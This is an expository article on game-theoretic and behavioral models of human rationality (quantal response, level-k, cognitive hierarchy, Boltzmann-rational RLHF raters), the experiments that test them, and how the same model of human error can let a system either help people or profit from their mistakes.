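# How an AI system's model of human rationality shapes whether it helps or exploits people

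## What does it mean for an AI system to have a model of human rationality?

An AI system that deals with people has to work from some account of how they choose, called its human model. A program that schedules coast guard patrols relies on a guess about where an attacker will strike, and a chatbot trained on people's ratings relies on an assumption about how well those ratings track what the raters wanted. The human model may be a formula that a programmer wrote, or it may be only implicit in the patterns of a language model's predictions. Either way, it affects how the system treats people.

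Most of the vocabulary for describing human models comes from game theory and economics.

### Games, equilibria and limited reasoners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game roughly as a situation in which each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. Setting a price while the shop across the street sets its own is a game, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not, because the weather does not depend on that choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

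Take a simple coin game. Two players each put a coin on the table. If the faces match, the first player wins a dollar from the second, and if they differ, the second wins a dollar from the first, so the payoffs are +1 and −1. A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the others do: if the second player is going to show heads, the first player's best response is heads. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The coin game has only one, in which both players show heads at random half the time. Formally, if u₁ and u₂ are the players' average payoffs, the strategies s* and t* form a Nash equilibrium when

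u₁(s*, t*) ≥ u₁(s, t*) for every s, and u₂(s*, t*) ≥ u₂(s*, t) for every t.

Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win less than is possible against a predictable opponent. A first player who mixes evenly averages zero against anybody. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, a first player who shows heads every round earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 dollars a round on average, but risks losing a dollar a round if the second player notices and switches to tails. To earn the extra 20 cents, the first player needs a correct model of the second player's habit. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) notes that poker programs that approximate a Nash equilibrium also win less than they could from weak opponents, because they assume opponents are perfectly rational.

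Economists have traditionally modeled people as perfectly rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes such an agent as having complete information about the options, foreseeing the consequences of each, and being able to solve whatever optimization problem picks out the best one. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted to replace this model with an account of choice that real organisms could carry out. Bounded rationality means choosing with limited reasoning, attention, memory or time, and so not always choosing what is best by one's own aims. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory of rational choice, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Someone who guesses instead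 is boundedly rational, and guessing is a sensible choice.

Researchers have built mathematical models of limited human rationality. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models limit how many steps ahead a player reasons. Quantal response models assume that people sometimes make mistakes, but make a mistake less often when it would hurt them more.

### Where the human model sits

The simplest case is a model of human rationality that a designer writes into the system. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a program of the same name that the US Coast Guard began using in April 2011 to schedule its patrols of the port of Boston. The program treats patrolling as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy before the other acts. The Coast Guard commits to a randomized schedule, and the attacker watches for a while and then picks a target. Suppose a patrol has a 50% chance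 of stopping an attack on some target, and the Coast Guard gains 150 points if the attack is foiled and loses 50 if it succeeds. The patrol is then worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50 points against an attack on that target.

The program then needs a forecast of which target the attacker will choose. ARMOR, an earlier program that Los Angeles International Airport adopted in 2007, modeled the attacker as perfectly rational. PROTECT's designers assumed quantal response, in which a number called precision (λ) sets how reliably the attacker chooses the better target. At 0 the attacker picks at random, and at infinity the attacker never errs. With Boston's payoffs, 0.5 looked close to random and 4 close to perfect, and the designers chose 1.5 because it gave the defender the best average result across that range. At that precision, an attacker choosing between two targets one payoff point apart picks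 the better one about 82% of the time.

Nobody measured the value λ = 1.5 on real attackers. An and colleagues showed in simulation that planning for λ = 1.5 beat planning for a perfect attacker across the whole range from 0.5 to 4. But the simulated attackers all followed quantal response, so the test helps in choosing λ but provides hardly any evidence about whether terrorists choose this way. The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess the port before and after PROTECT was introduced, and the team judged that deterrence had improved. Boat crews received better guidance in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from PROTECT. The Coast Guard was nonetheless satisfied with the program. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) dates PROTECT's use in New York to 2012 and reports that it spread to other ports.

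Researchers are still working on planners of this kind, now often for computer networks. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of placing decoys in a simulated network, one planned for a perfectly rational intruder and the other for a quantal responder. The second did better in all 144 scenarios in which the planner had misjudged the intruder, and gains across the study ran from 46% to 175%. These gains arose even though the two plans were often nearly identical, because the standard perfect-rationality analysis assumes that an intruder who is indifferent between several targets will pick the one that is best for the defender. Real networks contain many interchangeable machines, and an intruder who splits attacks evenly among them does more damage than the analysis predicts.

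A human model can also come in with a training method. Developers of chat assistants commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual steps. People compare pairs of answers and mark which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the gaps between scores predict those choices. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the standard assumption is

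P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

This is the rule that PROTECT applies to attackers, limited to two options, and β is another symbol for precision. With β = 1, people pick the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 95% of the time when it is three points. Machine learning researchers call a person who chooses like this Boltzmann-rational. An engineer who runs the procedure adopts this theory of the rater, even if no one on the team thinks of it as a theory.

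Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, but notes that preferences drift and depend on how a screen displays the options. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that developers typically hold β fixed, which treats every departure from a person's real preference as random noise, when many human errors are not random. In one well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and most judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the biased answer to such questions beat the correct one three times out of four. Fitting the standard formula to these data with β = 1 scores the biased answer ln 3, or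 about 1.1 points, above the correct one. The formula therefore treats a mistake that most people share as something they want. Even without a shared mistake, according to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the fit can put two items in the wrong order although the majority got every pair right.

Finally, a system can learn a model of people from data without anyone specifying it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several language models, the newest from 2024, to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a sure $5 against an even chance of $10. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would follow expected value far more closely than people do. Liu and colleagues suspect that edited text is part of the cause, because editors remove the slips and fallacies that would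 show how people think.

These categories can overlap in one project. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a player build houses in a game, and its developers had to choose a simulated player to train it with. Simulated players that played near-optimally built faster than human subjects but predicted the humans' moves poorly. Other simulated players imitated recorded human play, and one that remembered earlier moves predicted human moves better than one that didn't.

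### Predicting people and reading them

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes two uses of a human model, forward and inverse. A forward model predicts what a person will do from what they believe and want. For example, it predicts that someone who wants a burger and believes there is a burger joint down the street will walk down the street. An inverse model infers what a person believes and wants from what they do, so it would infer from the walk that the person wants a burger. PROTECT uses its human model forward, while RLHF uses its model inversely for reward inference, which means inferring what a person wants from their behavior.

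What an AI system infers about people's preferences from their choices depends on its model of how people choose. Suppose a delivery app starts with a 50% probability that a customer prefers burgers to salads, and the customer orders a burger. If the app assumes people order their favorite nine times in ten, Bayes' rule gives a 90% probability that this customer prefers burgers. If it assumes they do so only six times in ten, the probability is 60%. If it assumes they order at random, the probability stays at 50%.

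*Human irrationality* (2021) points out that inference from a person's behavior requires some assumption of rationality. In the paper's tests, though, treating a person with systematic biases as merely noisy could produce worse conclusions than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping the initial guess.

### Help, steering and exploitation

Helping a person means acting so that they do better by their own considered aims. *More Than Irrational* (2025) formalizes a version of this by defining the AI's reward at each step as the payoff from the person's task minus a penalty for intervening, with no penalty for staying quiet. An assistant built on this formula still needs accurate beliefs about the person's cognitive limits to tell when a hint is worth the interruption.

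Steering means arranging what a person sees or is offered to make a particular action more likely. A pharmacy website steers its customers whether it lists the cheap generic drug first or the expensive brand. Ho and Griffiths suggest that assistive robots might rearrange the settings in which people decide, to help them make better use of their limited attention and memory. This kind of steering would help people if it worked as intended.

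Exploitation means gaining from a person's predictable errors in a way that sets back the person's own considered aims. Predicting errors is not exploitation by itself. If a car's software predicts that a pedestrian staring at a phone will step off the curb, and the car brakes, it has used a model of human error to benefit the pedestrian. A subscription service that expects customers to forget to cancel, and hides the cancel button to make cancelling even less likely, exploits them.

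Game theorists use the word "exploit" in a narrower sense. Milec and colleagues measure how far a strategy exploits an opponent by how much more it earns than the value of the game, which is what it would earn if both sides played perfectly. In the coin game, that excess is the 20 cents a round. The two senses mostly coincide in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and exploitation there need not be sinister. Rahman and colleagues' decoys, for example, exist to make intruders err, and few people would object to that. Exploiting errors is different when the person making them is the one the system is supposed to serve.

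Both definitions depend on a person's "considered aims", and people disagree about how to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. A purely descriptive model can predict that someone will order takeout at midnight, but calling the order a mistake also requires a standard for judging it.

### Accuracy and interests

Whether an AI system's model of a person helps or hurts that person depends largely on how accurate the model is and whose interests the system uses it to pursue.

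An accurate model of human behavior is hard to obtain. Ho and Griffiths recall engineers asking them for the latest model in a form they could plug in, and having to tell them that none existed. Designers fall back on rationality because, once they have assigned values to the outcomes, the theory predicts behavior in any new situation, whereas a list of known biases does not show which one will matter next. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small, maliciously chosen biases in behavior can cause errors of any size in inferring what a person wants. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the inference error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those conditions usually hold, improving models of people should steadily improve inferences about what people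 want.

A more accurate model of a person helps them only if the system then acts on their behalf. The subscription service and a budgeting app could use the same forecast of who will forget to cancel, and the app would send those people a reminder. A better forecast would help the app remind more of the people who need it, but it could also help the service choose which customers to hide the cancel button from and make more money at their expense.

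## Which models of limited reasoning predict what people do?

The best-tested models of limited reasoning come from decades of experiments in which economists and psychologists watched people play simple games for money. Nearly all of these models limit how far ahead people think, allow for noisy choices, or do both.

The standard example of thinking ahead is the guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't be more than 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If everyone realizes this, nobody will guess above 66.7, so a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either. Repeating the argument forever leaves only 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but first-time players almost never guess 0.

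### Thinking a few steps ahead

The level-k model assumes that people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player does not reason about others at all. If level-0 players pick numbers at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player takes everyone else to be level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general,

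level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k.

(This ignores the small effect that a player's own guess has on the average.) To predict what a whole group will do, a modeler also needs the share of players at each level. If α_k is the share at level k, and π_k(a) is the probability that a level-k player chooses action a, the prediction is

P(a) = α₀π₀(a) + α₁π₁(a) + α₂π₂(a) + …

Most applied versions add a small chance that a player slips and does something else.

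It is a bit odd that a level-2 player, who is clever enough to see through level 1, should believe that everybody else is exactly level 1. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong fixed this in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions. They recommended a Poisson distribution for the levels, which has a single parameter τ, the average number of steps:

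f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are level 0, 33% are level 1 and 25% are level 2. In the guessing game, level-1 players still guess 33.3. Level-2 players know about levels 0 and 1, which occur in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so they expect 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to guess 33.3. They therefore expect an overall average of 40 and guess 26.7. Level-3 players expect an average of 35.9 and guess 23.9. Guesses in the level-k model head toward 0 as k grows, but guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model never fall below about 22, because even the deepest thinkers know that random guessers pull the average up.

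### Making cheap mistakes more often

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players may have wrong beliefs about others, but they act on those beliefs perfectly. Quantal response drops the assumption of perfect action. The two-option formula that PROTECT applies to attackers extends to any number of actions:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the average payoff the player expects from action a and the sum runs over every available action b. As before, λ = 0 gives random choice and an infinite λ gives a best response. The value of λ depends on the units: a precision of 0.2 with payoffs in cents is a precision of 20 with payoffs in dollars. A λ estimated in one setting therefore means little in another unless the payoffs are on the same scale.

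In a game, each player's expected payoff depends on what the others do, and the others' choices are noisy too. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey accounted for this in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the other players' actual choice probabilities. Players in this model make mistakes but correctly predict how often others do.

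Suppose a sponsor changes the coin game so that the first player wins $3 instead of $1 when both coins show heads, while the second player's payoffs stay the same. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player still shows heads half the time, and the second player shows heads a third of the time. Surprisingly, tripling the prize doesn't change the behavior of the player who could win it, because the first player's mix has to keep the second player indifferent between heads and tails, and the second player's payoffs haven't changed. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, the first player shows heads about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. Each player's frequency is the quantal response to the other's. Against a second player who shows heads 40% of the time, heads earns the first player 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 dollars and tails earns 0.2, and a gap of 0.4 at λ = 1 produces heads about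 60% of the time. The same calculation for the second player gives a gap of 0.4 in favor of tails, which produces heads about 40% of the time.

In a level-k model, a player chooses badly because they misjudge the other players, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium, the player judges the others correctly but does not reliably choose the best response.

### What people did in the founding experiments

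In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds of the guessing game, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. The multiplier was two-thirds for 67 people, one-half for 48 and four-thirds for 51.

With a multiplier of two-thirds, first-round guesses averaged 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody chose 0, the Nash equilibrium, which would have missed by a wide margin. A level-2 player guessing 22 would have come close to winning, and about a quarter of the guesses fell between 20 and 25. With a multiplier of one-half, level 2 means guessing 12.5, and nearly 30% of the guesses fell near that number. In both treatments, almost half of all guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell in the gap between them, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. The clusters moved when the multiplier did, so a fondness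 for particular numbers can't explain them.

That leaves about half of the guesses outside the two main clusters. About 10% of players in the two-thirds treatment guessed above 67, which can never do better than guessing 66.7. Level-k captures a real pattern in these data, but many people don't fit it.

A single guess per person is also weak evidence, since many different ways of reasoning can lead to a guess of 33. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) collected people's first responses to 16 different two-person guessing games. They varied the payoff rules so that competing theories implied clearly different guesses. They also recorded which payoff information each player looked up. This information was hidden at first, but players could open it at no cost, a method described further in *Studying Cognition via Information Search in Two-Person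 Guessing Game Experiments* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2007). Most players understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but many had an oversimplified picture of what the other player would do. A level-k model explained the predictable part of their departures from equilibrium well.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which level-k reasoning is about as easy as it can be. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious request for a player who doesn't think strategically is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. In the Nash equilibrium, players randomize between 15 and 20 so that each request in that range earns 20 shekels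 on average. For example, the other player has a 5% chance of asking for 20, so a request for 19 earns an average of 19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20.

The players were economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University, and those in the original game had not studied game theory. Arad and Rubinstein also tried two variants. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the "costless" variant, every number below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so a player who thinks one step further doesn't give up another shekel. The table gives the percentage of players who chose each number. The equilibrium column applies to the original game and the cycle variant.

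| Number | Equilibrium | Original (108 people) | Cycle (72 people) | Costless (53 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 17 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 19 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |

In the original game, 74% of players chose 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Only 7% chose 15 or 16, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Hardly anyone seems to have reasoned more than three steps ahead. The costless variant rules out the explanation that people stop at 17 because another step costs a shekel.

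These figures also show the value of an accurate model of human behavior. A player who knew the original distribution would have asked for 17 shekels and earned 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 on average, compared with about 20.3 from the equilibrium strategy. The experimenters would have paid the difference, because the bonus isn't taken from the other player.

### Testing the models on new games

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any experiment after the fact, so the better test is whether it predicts choices in games its makers didn't use to tune it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, ran this test on ten published datasets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They set each model's parameters using nine-tenths of the games, then scored the model by the probability it gave to people's actual choices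 in the remaining tenth. They left out Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data because games with 200 to 800 possible guesses took too long to compute.

In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, so the theory implied that the data were impossible. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players sometimes choose at random, but to fit the data, they had to assume that this happened well over half the time. Even with this change, the equilibrium model predicted worse than all five behavioral models on all but two of the datasets.

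The five models were level-k, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, quantal response equilibrium, noisy introspection (in which reasoning gets noisier the further ahead a player thinks) and quantal level-k. In quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, players think a limited number of steps ahead and also respond noisily. Neither the purely step-based models nor the purely noise-based ones were consistently better than the other group, but quantal level-k generally predicted best of the five, which suggests that people are limited in both ways.

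Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried more than two dozen variations and recommended a simpler model, the quantal cognitive hierarchy. Its players make a quantal response to the mixture of all lower levels, and it has only two parameters, τ and λ. It made the held-out choices about 10^110 times as likely as random picking would, against 10^109 for quantal level-k with its five parameters and 10^90 for the plain Poisson cognitive hierarchy. Each figure covers about 1,400 choices, so the best of these models gave what people did only about 20% more probability per choice than random picking would. For related models, the estimated precision was around 0.2 with payoffs in cents, so someone choosing between two actions whose payoffs differ by five cents would pick the better one about 73% of the time.

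In the pooled data, τ almost certainly lies between 0.70 and 0.76, well below the 1.5 that Camerer, Ho and Chong had offered as a reasonable all-purpose guess and that later papers often cited as an established finding. Taken literally, the lower value means that nearly half of people are level 0 and choose at random. The share is that high partly because the plain cognitive hierarchy has no other way to account for errors. Quantal level-k does, but its estimates still had 32% of people at level 0, with 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Many studies assume that there are no level-0 players at all. Arad and Rubinstein's preferred fit to the 11–20 game also needed random choice about a third of the time, even though they had designed the game to make reasoning easy.

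### What a neural network found that the theories had missed

Even 142 games are a small sample of all the games people could play. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) generated 2,416 games by computer. In each game, two players had two options each, with payoffs of 1 to 50 cents. The researchers recruited 4,673 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played 20 games, with a new partner every time and no feedback between games, for a total of 93,460 choices.

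Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory of behavior built in. They then scored each model of behavior by its "completeness", which is 0% if the model predicts no better than random choice and 100% if it predicts as well as the network. The table also gives R², the share of the variation in choices across games that each model accounts for.

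| Model | Completeness | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% | 0.22 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 0.71 |
| Level-1 quantal response with risk aversion | 82% | 0.75 |
| Best model with fixed parameters | 86.5% | 0.79 |
| Level-2 model with precision varying by game | 96% | 0.88 |
| Model with levels and precision varying by game | 97% | 0.89 |
| Neural network | 100% | 0.92 |

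The 24% for Nash equilibrium overstates how well it predicts choices, because it is based only on R². Equilibrium's squared error was 0.163, worse than the 0.088 from assuming that everyone flips a coin. Equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same option, which produces large errors when people split.

The older behavioral models do much better, but they stop short of the network because they use the same parameters for every game. The improved model keeps their structure and changes only this. Its players still think two steps ahead, work out what each option is worth, and choose noisily:

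P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(G)[U(A) − U(B)])).

U(A) and U(B) are the values a player expects from options A and B, allowing for a dislike of risk. The new part is λ(G), a precision that a small neural network computes from the payoffs of game G. A second network computes the precision that the player attributes to the opponent. If one option is worth 10 points more than the other, 95% of players would choose it in an easy game where λ(G) is 0.3, but only 62% would in a confusing game where λ(G) is 0.05.

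Because the model has interpretable parts, Zhu and colleagues could test which ones mattered most for its predictions. Letting players' own precision vary from game to game improved predictions more than letting their beliefs about the opponent's precision vary. So how well people carry out their own side of the decision changes most between games. They then looked for features of a game that lower precision and combined them into an index of complexity. Games were harder when one player could win much more than the other, when payoffs varied a lot, and when reaching equilibrium took more steps of reasoning. They were easier when a single equilibrium outcome was the best possible result for both players.

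In a test with 500 new games, 1,008 new people took longer over the games that the index rated as more complex and felt less sure of their answers. The correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. The features behind the index account for only a third of the variation in the precision that the network assigns, so most of what the network has learned about difficulty still can't be described plainly. The dataset contains only games with two options per player, and Zhu and colleagues excluded games like the coin game, in which every equilibrium requires players to randomize. They also modeled differences between games but not between people.

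Still, the result is evidence against any human model that uses one precision value for every choice, as PROTECT does for attackers and reward models usually do for raters. A single value will overestimate people's reliability in hard choices and underestimate it in easy ones.

### Where the reasoning starts

Every step-based model depends on its level 0, because all the higher levels respond to it directly or indirectly. In the guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds, a guess of 33 is level 1 if level 0 averages 50, but level 2 if level 0 averages 75. Nagel checked whether players might be starting from 100. With a multiplier of one-half, a start of 100 fits about as well as 50, since each player is counted one level higher. With a multiplier of four-thirds it fails, because every step from 100 stays at 100 and the actual guesses clustered elsewhere. Only a start of 50 fit the guesses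 in all three treatments.

Other games offer no such check. Arad and Rubinstein cite a hide-and-seek game in which Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri assumed a particular level 0 and found many level-3 and level-4 players. Stefan Penczynski later studied the arguments that players gave in the same game and found that the players had no common starting point and that few reasoned more than two steps beyond their own. The 11–20 game largely avoids this problem because requesting 19 is the best response both to someone who requests 20 and to someone who picks at random.

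A modeler can also learn level 0 from data. GameNet, a neural network from 2016, does this and then adds strategic players on top. It became the most accurate predictor of first-time play. But *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) proves that GameNet's supposed level 0 can predict what the opponent will do and respond to it, which a level-0 player is not meant to do. GameNet's good predictions therefore don't show how much strategic reasoning people do.

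ElementaryNet, their replacement, provably cannot reason strategically at level 0. Before a game reaches its main network, the two players' payoffs in each outcome are combined into a single number, such as their sum. Strategic reasoning requires a player to know both which action is better for them and what their opponent wants. They can't work out the first from the sums alone, or the second from their own payoffs alone. The level-0 network can still learn rules such as "go for the biggest payoff" or "go for the fairest outcome."

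d'Eon and colleagues tested the two networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies. On its own, ElementaryNet predicted poorly, and did worse than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters. With a single layer of strategic players added, it did as well as GameNet. This is good evidence that many people do reason about their opponents, and that one step of such reasoning, on top of some simple rules of thumb, is enough to match the best predictions available for these games. A second or third layer made the predictions worse, perhaps because the larger models overfitted the data. The result also suggests that some of the people whom Wright and Leyton-Brown's models treated as choosing at random were in fact following a rule.

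### Does a level describe how a person thinks?

A level-k model could predict choices well even if nobody thinks in levels, but there is fairly strong evidence that people do in the 11–20 game. After the players had chosen, Arad and Rubinstein asked them, without warning, to write down their reasons. Almost everyone who chose 18 or 19 described reasoning step by step from 20, as did 77% of those who chose 17. Players who chose 16 or lower often said they had guessed, and only one of them described a fourth step. A choice of 17 therefore usually reflects three steps of reasoning, but lower choices almost never reflect the four to nine steps that the model would assign them.

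A choice can also look sophisticated without coming from deeper reasoning. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter (2013) found that people under time pressure played closer to equilibrium. Time pressure is unlikely to make people reason more deeply. Lindner and Sutter suggest that it makes the higher numbers less attractive, and that the match with equilibrium may be a coincidence.

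In more complicated games, choices alone may not identify a player's level of reasoning. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always pays more in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. The 394 students played 25 such games, choosing one of ten strategies at the start of each. In the first and last games, they also reported which strategies they expected from others. One student might choose to defect in every round because she thinks others pick their strategies at random, which is level-1 reasoning. Another might do the same because she expects everyone else to defect in every round, which is level-2 reasoning, and only their stated beliefs would distinguish the two students.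 Using choices and beliefs together, Gill and Rosokha could classify a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2, and those who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to be level 2.

A level that a system estimates from someone's play in one game is a shaky basis for predicting what they will do in a different one. In 2015, Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber had the same people play two families of games and found no correlation between a person's estimated levels in one family and in the other. Levels also shifted between versions of the 11–20 game, even though Arad and Rubinstein had randomly assigned students from the same classes to the two versions. A small change in the rules cut the share of level-3 choices from 32% to 10% and raised the share of level-1 choices from 12% to 47%. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that players expected more people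 to ask for 20 and adjusted to that. On this view, a player's level depends partly on what they think the other players will do, and not only on the limits of their intelligence.

### What changes with practice

People also change their play as they gain experience. In Nagel's two-thirds treatment, the median guess in each group fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Players may have been learning to think more steps ahead, or they may have been taking the same number of steps from a lower starting point. To find out which, Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average instead of against 50. By that measure, two steps remained the most common depth in every round, and Nagel concluded that reasoning was not getting deeper. Most players seemed to follow a simpler rule. If their last guess had been too high relative to the average of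 the round before it, they chose a lower guess relative to the latest average, and they did the reverse if it had been too low. About 73% of their adjustments fit this rule.

Some of Nagel's players may also have reasoned more deeply in later rounds. The share of guesses at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, while the share at one step fell from 21% to 10%. Gill and Rosokha likewise found more level-2 players in the last of their 25 games than in the first, and they cite several earlier studies with similar results.

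How much people learn depends on the game. In the guessing game with a multiplier of four-thirds, the best guess was 100 from the second round on. The share of players who chose it rose from 16% in that round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. Lindner and Sutter found little or no learning when people played the 11–20 game repeatedly. That game has no single right answer, because whenever one request becomes popular, asking for one shekel less becomes the better choice.

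The large comparisons by Wright and Leyton-Brown, Zhu and colleagues, and d'Eon and colleagues all use games that people were not playing repeatedly. Their models are therefore better at predicting what someone will do the first time they face a situation than what the same person will do the fiftieth time.

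## Why can one model of human error serve both to help and to exploit?

A forecast that someone will make a mistake leaves open what to do about it. Suppose a system offers a person two phone plans. Plan A is worth 10 points to the person and earns the system 1 point. Plan B is worth only 8 to the person but earns the system 6. The system can't change these terms and decides only whether to list B next to A. If the person chooses by quantal response with a precision (λ) of 0.5, the probability that they pick the worse plan is

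P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × (10 − 8))) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.2689,

or about 27%. With only A on the list, the system earns 1. With both, it earns 1 + 5 × 0.2689 = 2.34 on average, because each sale of B brings in 5 points more than a sale of A. The person gets 10 with only A on the list and 10 − 2 × 0.2689 = 9.46 with both, so listing B costs them 0.54 points. A system built to maximize income will list B. A system built to serve the person will use the same 27% as its reason to leave B off.

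A system that assumes perfect rationality has no reason to list plan B or to remove it. It predicts that the person will always pick A, so it expects to earn 1 and expects the person to get 10 whether or not B is listed. A designer who relies on this assumption won't set out to profit from B. But if B is on the list for some other reason, the designer won't notice that it is hurting people or that removing it would help them.

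The table shows what happens at other levels of precision when the system lists both plans.

| Precision (λ) | Chance of picking B | System's average income | Person's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.34 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| Infinite | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The system's extra income is always 5 × P(B) and the person's loss is always 2 × P(B), so anything that makes the person more likely to err increases both.

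The conflict comes from the payments rather than the forecast. If plan A earned the system 6 and plan B earned it 1, listing both would bring in 4.66 on average and listing only A would bring in 6. A system that maximized only income would then remove B, and the person would gain 0.54 points as a side effect.

### Mistakes, tastes and what to do about them

Removing B is a blunt way to help, because some customers might have good reasons to want it. Suppose B is worth 12 points to some people, who choose as precisely as everyone else. Removing it leaves each of them 1.46 points worse off on average. If they make up more than 27% of the customers, removing B does more harm than good. Putting A at the top of the list is a gentler way to help. The editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) describes the aim of such nudges as helping people make better choices "as judged by themselves", without taking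 any option away. It calls arrangements that make wise decisions harder "sludge".

A seller also has to know whether a customer's behavior reflects a taste or a mistake, because the most profitable responses to the two can be opposite. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) shows this with a simple model of a monopoly bank. The bank charges a maintenance fee and a fee for each dollar overdrawn. At any given overdraft fee, some customers overdraw $2 more than the others. If these heavy users make up a quarter of the customers and the bank can't identify them, it charges everyone 50 cents per dollar overdrawn.

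Now suppose the bank learns who the heavy users are. If they overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank makes their overdrafts free and charges them $11 for the account, which is all the account is worth to them. If they overdraw by accident, they don't expect to overdraw more than anyone else and won't pay more for an account, so the bank instead raises their overdraft fee to $2 per dollar. That leaves each of them $4 worse off than with no account, compared with $1 worse off before the bank could identify them.

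A bank that assumed perfect rationality would think these customers overdraw on purpose and offer them the $11 account. They would turn it down because they believe an account with free overdrafts is worth $5 to them, so they would avoid the higher fee as a result of the bank's mistake. But a regulator who made the same assumption would conclude that people who pay large overdraft fees must be getting their money's worth.

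In this model, competition doesn't lower the overdraft fee. Customers who don't expect to pay the fee don't look for a bank with a lower one, so banks compete on the maintenance fee instead. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that firms sort customers by their mistakes, but they think it likely.

### If plan B appears three times
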